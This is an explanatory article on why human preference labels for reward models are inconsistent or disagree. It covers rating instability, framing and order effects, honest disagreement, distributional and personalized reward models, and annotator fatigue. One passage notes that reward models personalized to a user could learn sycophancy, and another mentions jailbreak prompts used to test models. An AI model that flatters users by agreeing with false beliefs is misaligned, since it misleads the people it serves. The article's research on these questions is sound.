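They applied the first two tests to two existing datasets. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with language models and rate their responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100, without showing them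 any responses.

### How often ratings changed

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include many differences that aren't contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts and responses. In the others, the participant may have liked one response better. In PluriHarms, the researchers judged that some of the similar prompts differed in harmfulness. In 106 of the 240 pairs, the participant gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

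The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. It rises to about 55% with a much larger pool and the same thresholds. When Kirk and colleagues looked only at identical responses, a participant's scores differed by 5.8 points on average, which suggests that large swings on identical content are less common than either percentage implies.

To study clear contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases in which a participant had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. They classified them as follows:

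| Type of answer | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A user says hello and the model offers to help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The model stays neutral on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The model only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The model agrees with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

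The researchers selected these cases for their large contradictions, so the cases show that such contradictions occur but not how common they are. The classification also depends on judgment, since one criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the exchange. The researchers classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but that criterion made this result almost inevitable.

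Some of the changes may have been reasonable. PRISM participants rated up to four responses side by side at the first turn and two at each later turn. A plain greeting might deserve a lower score next to a warmer one, or in the middle of a conversation.

### The same request in different words

The evidence on framing comes from only seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent. In one of these, both prompts asked how to increase a nuclear reactor's output by manipulating boron while defeating its safety systems. One participant rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

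Across the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the differences were larger than 30 points. The pairs varied a lot:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average score, first version | Average score, second version | Share of people whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

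The reactor pair is the best evidence that wording affects scores, because the average fell by 15 points. But the first version mentions ignoring alarms and increasing reactivity rapidly, so some participants may have thought it was more dangerous. For the app prompts, individual scores changed a lot but in both directions, and the averages stayed almost the same. Ordinary variation in how people use a 100-point scale could explain this. Nobody rated an identical PluriHarms prompt twice, so we don't know how much the scores would have changed if the wording had stayed the same.

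### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency differently, comparing how much each person's ratings varied across prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and checked whether the majority rated it above 50.

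Their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority judgment for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more lenient instead of adding noise evenly. But ratings within a theme can vary without contradicting each other. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones will give more varied ratings than someone who scores them all near 90. Filtering could therefore remove careful annotators, or replace a lenient standard with a strict one that is no more correct. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the filtered data,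 and they say it remains an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Could inattention explain it?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone would not fully explain these inconsistencies, which they say persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous questions consistently, and vary with the wording and type of content.

This reply is stronger for some of the evidence than for the rest. Careless ratings unrelated to the wording would not lower the average for one reactor prompt by 15 points. But a participant could pass an attention check and still move the slider carelessly when rating a greeting, because the greeting doesn't matter. Annotators' backgrounds don't help much in identifying the inconsistent ones either, since demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

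### Ratings and choices

The evidence so far comes from ratings of single items, while most preference labels record a choice between two. Ratings can change even when the choice would stay the same. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that one person may use a rating scale differently on different days. If someone gives A and B scores of 70 and 60 on Monday and 90 and 80 on Tuesday, both ratings rise by 20 points, but the person still prefers A.

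An early comparison of the two formats found a lot of disagreement. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of them or call them equal. The ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of 500 pairs. In most of these, one format gave a tie and the other a winner:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---:|
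| Both formats favored the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one format gave a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats favored opposite responses | 14.2% |

Equal ratings for two responses don't contradict a preference for one of them, because a seven-point scale can't show small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness ratings. Overall, the strength and direction of their preferences closely followed the differences in ratings (correlation 0.90).

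The outright reversals are harder to dismiss. When ratings and choices in the 2023 study each favored one response, they favored different ones about a third of the time. Bansal and colleagues collected the ratings and choices independently, so some reversals may reflect differences between annotators. But they found that in some cases the format seemed to change what people looked for. For one pair of responses, the people choosing between them liked the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the denser one down.

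*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later compared ratings and rankings from the same people. The researchers invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back to talk with four models at once. After each set of conversations, participants ranked the models and also rated them from 0 to 100. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which means that, ignoring ties, ratings and rankings ordered about 21% of pairs differently, even though participants gave both in a single sitting with the same conversations in front of them.

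Participants' general views seemed more stable. When shown what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement, and nearly half of the participants edited theirs when given the chance.

The format can also change which training method seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by choosing, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the model trained on choices gained 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings gained 5.0. A developer who tests a model in the same format used for training may overestimate how much it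 has improved.

### Order and medium

The order of the responses has a small effect on which one people choose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators chose the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. The researchers couldn't tell whether people favored the later response or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues randomized the positions, which rules out the second explanation. Participants ranked the model in the last position best 28.6% of the time, compared with 23% to 24% for each of the other three positions.

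On an evenly matched pair, a 5.1-point difference corresponds to a bonus of about 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the order is random, each response is equally likely to get the bonus, which adds only a little noise. If one model's responses always appear second, the bonus biases the labels toward that model. Later analysts can't correct for this bias unless the dataset records the order.

The effect of order is much larger when AI judges replace human annotators. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four AI judges on 1,200 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o stood in for the human participants and ranked the first model best in 44.9% of its own conversations and the last model best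 in 7.2%.

Ratings can also depend on whether annotators read or hear a response. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new annotators rated PRISM responses as text or as audio. The text ratings closely matched those of the original participants, but the audio ratings were about 7 points higher on average. Different people rated the text and the audio, so the study shows a difference between group averages, not a change in any one person's answers. If annotators heard one response and read the other, the difference in format could affect which one they preferred.

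### Context that the prompt leaves out

Sometimes an annotator changes their answer because the question is incomplete. Suppose a user asks how vaccines work, and response A is a simple explanation while response B is a technical one. If the annotator imagines that a child is asking, they choose A 90% of the time. If they imagine a medical student, they choose A 10% of the time. If they imagine a child in 60% of cases, the overall share for A is

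$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a gap of 0.3 in favor of A. But the annotator has two strong preferences, with gaps of 2.2 in opposite directions. More labels would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise without revealing either preference.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) proposes stating the context and then learning which response is better in that context. The researchers built datasets in which a change of context can reasonably reverse the preference. A reward model trained this way can score the simple answer higher for a child and the technical one higher for a student. The developer still has to tell the model who is asking or have the model infer it.

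### What developers can do

The simplest check is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, so that people are less likely to remember their first answers. Repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels adds $250 at 50 cents a label.

Repeated questions can identify annotators who answer almost at random, but they can't measure reliability precisely. The researchers suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even with 20, someone whose true rate of agreement with themselves is 80% will typically score anywhere from 62% to 98%. The score also depends on how hard the pairs are. If a careful annotator would choose A 60% of the time, they will give the same answer twice only 52% of the time. A fair comparison between annotators therefore needs the same repeated pairs for everyone,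 including some with an obvious answer.

A developer can offset order effects by showing each pair in one order to half the annotators and in the reverse order to the rest. On an evenly matched pair, a small advantage from being shown second then cancels out. If one annotator sees both orders and picks the same position each time, the developer can record a tie, as Bansal and colleagues did for their AI annotator. Recording a tie removes the false preference, but it doesn't show whether the annotator actually prefers one of the responses.

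Developers can test the effect of wording in a similar way, by giving equivalent versions of a question to different annotators. A gap between the average answers suggests that the wording matters, and the developer can then rewrite the question. The versions must have the same meaning. Adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy, for example, introduces a second criterion. When a response is accurate but badly written, asking about accuracy and clarity separately stops annotators from switching between them.

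A "no preference" option spares people from inventing a preference, but some may use it to avoid a difficult judgment. Developers also need to decide how to handle these ties in training. Bansal and colleagues discarded them, which can exaggerate a preference. If 30 people choose A, 10 choose B and 60 have no preference, discarding the ties gives A 75% of the votes, a log-odds gap of 1.1. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives A 60%, a gap of 0.4.

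Developers can also give less weight to labels from inconsistent annotators. This helps if those annotators answer more randomly than others, but it can do harm if they labeled harder pairs, or if consistent annotators have different standards, as the 13-point difference in PluriHarms suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues give a formula for such weighting but don't test how it affects a trained model.

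### Consistent but mistaken annotators

None of these checks will identify an annotator who misunderstands the question the same way every time. Suppose the developer wants "helpful" to mean that an answer solves the user's problem, but one annotator takes it to mean informative. That annotator will choose the more informative response whenever they are asked and whichever response comes first. Their consistency score could be perfect, and weighting by consistency would give their labels more influence. The same is true of someone who always prefers the longer answer.

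*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes annotators who agreed with themselves much more than with each other. They rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating changed by more than one point, but agreement between annotators about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The annotators may have had different ideas of what counts as similar meaning, or applied the same idea more or less strictly.

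To find out whether annotators disagree because they have misread the criterion, a developer has to ask them how they understand it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators for important datasets and testing whether particular questions work differently for different groups. Clearer instructions with examples can help if annotators have misread the criterion, but rewriting the instructions won't resolve disagreement among annotators who understand it the same way.

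## Disagreement between annotators that is not error

Two annotators can understand the instructions in the same way, think carefully, and still prefer different responses. In such honest disagreement, each label correctly records its annotator's judgment. Whether a minority label counts as wrong depends on which judgment the labels are meant to capture.

### Why it looks like noise

When a dataset omits the annotators' identities, an even split could mean that everyone chose at random or that two groups have fixed, opposite preferences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that nobody has a preference and the form required a choice. They prove that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish the three cases, however many are collected. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, personalize in the second, and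 record a tie or ask a better question in the third.

Asking the same people again distinguishes random choices from fixed preferences. When annotators split evenly on a pair, two labels from different people disagree half the time in either case. Two labels from the same person also disagree half the time if that person chooses at random, but never if they have a fixed preference. In general, lasting differences between people account for the gap between how often they disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves. A "no preference" option then identifies the people who had no preference.

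Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous labels for each question. Real datasets usually have three to five labels per pair, so a developer would have to pool repeated labels from many pairs. The developer would then learn how much lasting disagreement the dataset contains, but not which pairs it affects. Lasting disagreement can also include mistakes, because an annotator who misreads the criterion the same way every time adds to it.

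### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference between two scores as a preference. They called a pair diverging if annotators favored different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

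The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why people had disagreed. A pair could have several causes:

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The request was unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
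| A refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Both refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or broken text in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server and the other showed the prompt a server would display, and both are sensible readings of the request.

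Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste or perspective rather than annotator error. Their examples make this plausible, but the percentages can't establish it. If four annotators had identical preferences and each slipped at random on 10% of pairs, they would still disagree on 34% of pairs. The list of causes has no category for such slips, since its last row covers mistakes in the responses. The researchers also inferred the causes without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with one another about them. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, one annotator significantly preferred one response and another significantly preferred the other. Random slips would explain these disagreements less easily.

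Reward models' scores don't reflect these splits well. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores. The scores it gave the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most of them called a tie, and 1.34 when they sharply disagreed, which is closer to a clear win than to a tie. In MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner on 74% of the pairs where annotators diverged and 73% of the pairs where they agreed.

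### What training does with a mixed group

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model, such as which annotator gave the label. They prove that ordinary preference learning with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal coverage of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

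Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A:

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Annotators prefer A to B by 60 to 40, yet a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the data ranks B first. At the best fit, each option's total predicted wins across all comparisons must equal its total wins in the data. If A had the higher score, the model would predict more total wins for A than for B, but A has fewer. The fitted model scores B about 0.3 higher than A and so predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

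B leads because of its comparisons with C. Without C in the data, A would come first, so the ranking depends partly on which other responses the developer happened to collect. B is still a defensible choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% of people rank A last. But the developer is using Borda count, even if they have never heard of it.

The rule also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Leaving it out saves most users a moment and may cost a few of them their chance of affording college. Averaging everyone's benefit would favor including it, but the researchers prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone. (Giving more weight to intense preferences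 has its own danger, since some of the most intense preferences are extreme.)

Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, the averages become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so their favorite, A, wins.

When annotators disagree about where on a range the best option lies, a model trained on their labels can produce a compromise that nobody wants. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. For each comparison, a randomly chosen annotator picks between two cups at random temperatures, and the dataset records the choice but not who made it. The model trained on these labels serves lukewarm coffee.

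Suppose, for simplicity, that two people compare cups of coffee whose temperatures are spread evenly on a scale from −10 to 10. One person likes iced coffee at −2.5 best, the other likes a warmer cup at 2.5, and each picks the cup closer to their favorite. Each favorite wins all of one person's comparisons and half of the other's, while a lukewarm cup at 0 wins three quarters of each person's comparisons. All three cups win 75% on average, so the reward model can't distinguish the lukewarm cup from either favorite.

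Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in a language model trained on the choices of two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. The model wrote many medium-length sentences. When they instead simulated a single annotator who liked both lengths, the model learned to write both short and long sentences.

### Hard cases

Suppose four annotators find a post in African American English offensive, and a fifth, who speaks the dialect, finds it friendly. All five are sincere. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which models trained on public toxicity labels marked tweets in this dialect as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Some of the original labels were therefore given without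 knowing the dialect, and the annotators might have withdrawn them if they had known it.

Annotators' attitudes also affect their ratings. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two studies of toxicity ratings in *Annotators with Attitudes*, one of them with 641 people. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic and anti-Black posts as less toxic. More information might not change those ratings. If the developer wants to know whether a post would offend the people it addresses, an annotator who speaks the dialect has the best claim to be right, even if four others disagree.

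Such judgments might carry over into reward models, though the evidence is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which predicted preferences about 4 percentage points less accurately after software had translated the texts into African American Language. All 17 also scored the translated responses lower. But on pairs of texts written by people, only six models significantly favored the mainstream version and nine favored the African American Language version, so awkward translations may explain part of the result.

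Two annotators can agree on every fact about a request but weigh its risks differently, so that one finds a refusal prudent and the other finds it useless. Neither label is an error until the developer adopts a policy on such requests and asks annotators to apply it. Without a policy, whoever judges the answers decides. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply, the AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

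In one HelpSteer2 pair, a response recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, for an unrelated algebra problem. Suppose four laypeople prefer a fluent answer with an error like this, which only an expert notices. If the target is a correct answer, the expert is right and the laypeople are wrong. Repeating the question probably wouldn't reveal their mistake, because they reported their judgments correctly and would give the same ones again, so the test would count this as lasting disagreement.

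It therefore helps to ask whether people would change their label if they saw what the other side saw. The laypeople probably would, and so would some who misread the dialect, but the two people who disagree about the refusal probably wouldn't. A developer can find out by asking annotators to explain their labels and then judge each other's explanations, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did. The test is imperfect because a persuasive but false explanation can also change people's minds.

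### Two opposite mistakes

A developer who treats honest disagreement as noise removes minority judgments. Majority voting turns an 80–20 split into a unanimous one. RE-PO, which estimates annotators' reliability, could rate people with a minority taste as unreliable, as it could the specialist in the earlier example, and even train the model toward the opposite of what they chose. This effect is weaker if those people also label pairs on which everyone agrees.

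An annotator's reliability score can also be low because they labeled too few examples for a stable estimate. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) attributes most of its very low scores to this.

Choosing one winner also hides cases where several answers are acceptable. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support. In one of the paper's examples, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would give at least two responses majority support on about 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore doesn't show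 that such differences in perspective are common.

The opposite mistake is to treat noise as disagreement. Suppose every annotator prefers the answer with the safe dose of a medicine, but 20% of the labels are accidental errors. If a developer interprets the 80–20 split as a difference in values and trains a model to reproduce it, the model will recommend the wrong dose one time in five.

### Keeping annotator identities

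Storing an anonymous code for each annotator lets a developer check whether the same people are in the minority across many pairs. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, urge dataset builders to publish individual labels. HelpSteer2 at first included only averaged scores and left out pairs with high disagreement, but its creators later released the individual annotations.

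*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much preferences vary between people. This is why codes that identify annotators matter, but knowing who gave each label isn't enough to determine whether the variation comes from taste or bias.

### Predicting a range of scores

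A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In the version with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the probability that someone prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A response that some people love and others hate should get a large σ.

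Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The training data didn't include which criterion applied to each pair. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model, which predicts probabilities over a set of score categories, did so for 32% when responses were compared by their average scores. The figure fell to 13% when responses were compared by the low end of their predicted ranges, which penalizes answers that the two criteria rate differently. Accuracy on helpfulness was then 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

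Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on every annotator's label, including ties and the strength of each preference. They measured how often a model rates a pair that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than one they agreed on. Guessing would give 50%, and ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%. The best distributional models reached 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, which is still far from reliable. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a similar limit for ratings, with correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual disagreement.

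Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the formula's predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the size of the ranges. They therefore also record, for some responses, whether the quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. In their experiments, these extra labels came from other reward models or AI judges, which may add their own biases.

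A single mean and standard deviation describe one cluster of opinion, but *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that annotators often form separate or opposing clusters. A model that allows several peaks can represent these clusters. Still, we can't tell from the distribution's shape whether the people at one end have different tastes or made a mistake.

### Personalized reward models

With annotator identities, a developer can learn a separate reward for each person. Learning each one from scratch would take too many labels, so the method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few reward functions that everyone shares and gives each annotator their own weights:

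$$r_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\,V_k(x,y)$$

Here $V_k$ is one of the $K$ shared functions and $w_{nk}$ is the weight that annotator $n$ gives it. If one function rewards brevity and another rewards detail, a few labels may be enough to estimate a new user's weights. Developers can also fit one reward to each group of similar annotators. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a way to fit several reward functions without grouping annotators, so that the functions' combined choices match the overall split among annotators.

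*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that leading reward models do poorly at predicting individual users' preferences. When a model learns one person's preferences from only a few labels, a couple of labeling mistakes can look like an unusual taste. If a user rewards agreement with a false belief, a reward model personalized to that user would also favor that agreement, so personalization can entrench sycophancy.

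Personalization works for the coffee drinkers because each can have the cup they like without affecting the other. It doesn't settle whether a model should explain how to cut down a stop sign, one of the requests in the jailbreak test, because the answer could also affect drivers at that junction.

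## Fatigue, low effort and labels made by a chatbot

Telling taste from error only makes sense if annotators read both responses and report their own judgment, and some don't. A careful annotator can tire during the day. Another may click through the pairs for the pay without ever trying. Others paste the task into a chatbot and submit its choice. Their labels all look the same in the dataset, with one response chosen and one rejected, but they damage training in different ways.

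### What happens to the labels

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator's effort with one number, η, the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully. The annotator labels the rest by coin toss, so the flip rate is (1 − η)/2. If an annotator's η falls from 90% in the morning to 60% in the evening, their flip rate rises from 5% to 20%. Someone who never tries has an η of zero and a flip rate of 50%.

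People who take shortcuts can do more harm than people who answer at random. If the order of the responses is random, always picking the first one is about as bad as tossing a coin. But suppose 30% of labels come from people who always pick the longer response. On a pair that splits careful annotators evenly, the longer response then gets 65% of the votes, instead of the 50% it would get if those people tossed coins. The Bradley-Terry model turns that 65% into a score gap of 0.6.

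Long runs of the same choice can reveal an annotator who keeps clicking the same button. If the better response is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a careful annotator's runs of "left" or "right" average two labels, and we expect about one run of ten or more in 1,000 labels. But a person who clicks at random produces the same pattern, so normal runs don't show that the annotator was paying attention.

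A chatbot may well give better labels than a tired person, but annotators who all use the same chatbot make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, five annotators who were each independently wrong 20% of the time produced a wrong majority on 5.8% of pairs. If three of them start using the same chatbot, and it gives all three the same answer, their votes always decide the majority. A chatbot that is wrong on only 10% of pairs then makes the majority wrong on 10% of pairs, up from 5.8%, even though the average label has become more accurate.

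### Do annotators tire?

There is very little direct evidence on fatigue in preference labeling. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) compared three ways of collecting preferences, with five professional annotators using each. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators chose between two responses, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 with Du's method, in which they used sliders to record support for and opposition to each response.

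Du doesn't define quality or give a margin of error where it lists these rates. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a steady loss of 0.08 an hour would add up to 0.64 over an eight-hour day, which is hard to believe. Each method also had different annotators, so one or two people who tire easily could explain the differences between methods.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read before choosing. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The text was blurry until participants moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could track which words each person uncovered and for how long. Participants often skipped the ends of responses, and they skipped about 40% more words in the response they rejected than in the one they chose. An annotator can therefore miss a mistake near the end of a response without being tired.

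Few participants in PreferRead made no effort. They uncovered less than a tenth of the words in only 1.9% of trials, and some of those may have been accidental clicks. But all 300 participants had good approval ratings, and each judged only ten pairs, so we can't tell from this study what they would do after a hundred.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) shows what a decline over time might look like in a different task. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Over seven batches, agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, with a clear increase for two of the three students. The researchers think the students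 were becoming less engaged and had begun to label with little thought.

The longer runs have other possible explanations. Given the final mix of labels, a careful annotator who saw the tweets in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels, so a modest change in the tweets could account for the increase. Some later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines at the university.

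The high agreement at the start may be misleading too. Agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. To stay that close on 901 tweets, the students must have worked through the list almost in step. They couldn't see each other's labels, but if they sat together and talked, some of the later decline just reflects that they stopped doing so.

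Much larger studies of other tasks have found little decline. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analyzed about nine million annotations of images by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They followed workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, some over several months:

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
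|---|---:|---:|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The workers also got about 25% faster at checking answers. But a few drifted into minimal effort, writing nearly the same generic sentences for every image. By the researchers' measure, about 7% of workers did this on the description task and 2% on the question task.

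These results are reassuring about boredom over weeks or months, but less so about fatigue during a long day. Hata and colleagues measured each worker's progress from their first task to their last, so someone who tired every evening and recovered overnight would look steady. The workers could also stop whenever they liked, while an annotator with a quota may not be able to. The researchers judged accuracy by the majority vote of other workers, which would hide any decline in standards that they all shared.

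Survey research is a closer comparison because it has tested repeated choices between two options. In one set of experiments, about 6,500 people chose between invented presidential candidates 30 times in a row. The candidates' party and education influenced the first choice a little more than the second, but their influence barely changed from the second choice to the thirtieth. In other surveys, people answered later questions faster and more uniformly. Comparing two tables of facts about candidates is also easier than checking two long answers for mistakes, so preference labeling may be more tiring.

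### Stress that annotators share

Working conditions could change what annotators like as well as how carefully they read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people under sustained stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional support and unconditional validation. Distressing prompts in the preference task might cause this stress, or annotators might bring it with them from other work, such as labeling violent content for safety filters.

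Unlike ordinary fatigue, this would push labels in one direction, mostly on prompts about distress or loneliness. Annotators at the same company may share schedules, rules and upsetting material, so their judgments could also shift together. In an example with made-up numbers, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk divide 1,000 annotators into groups of 200 and assume a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The 1,000 annotators then provide only as much evidence as 48 independent ones.

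Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the hypothesis. They review evidence of psychological strain mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and they found little about preference ranking. A direct test would need records of annotators' earlier work, which preference datasets usually lack. The hypothesis would look weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions.

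### Deadlines, spam and chatbots at work

Some annotators have little time to be careful. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, described contractors who earned as little as $14 an hour and had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. Their work included preference labels, as when one contractor compared two answers about a Florida law for helpfulness and relevance. Alba doesn't say whether the three-minute limit applied to comparisons, but someone who reads 240 words a minute would need more than three minutes just to read two 400-word answers.

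The instructions also told contractors that they didn't need to do a rigorous fact check when judging helpfulness. Google replied that these ratings did not directly affect its models' output and were only one of its ways of improving accuracy. It also said that the contractors' employers set their hours and working conditions.

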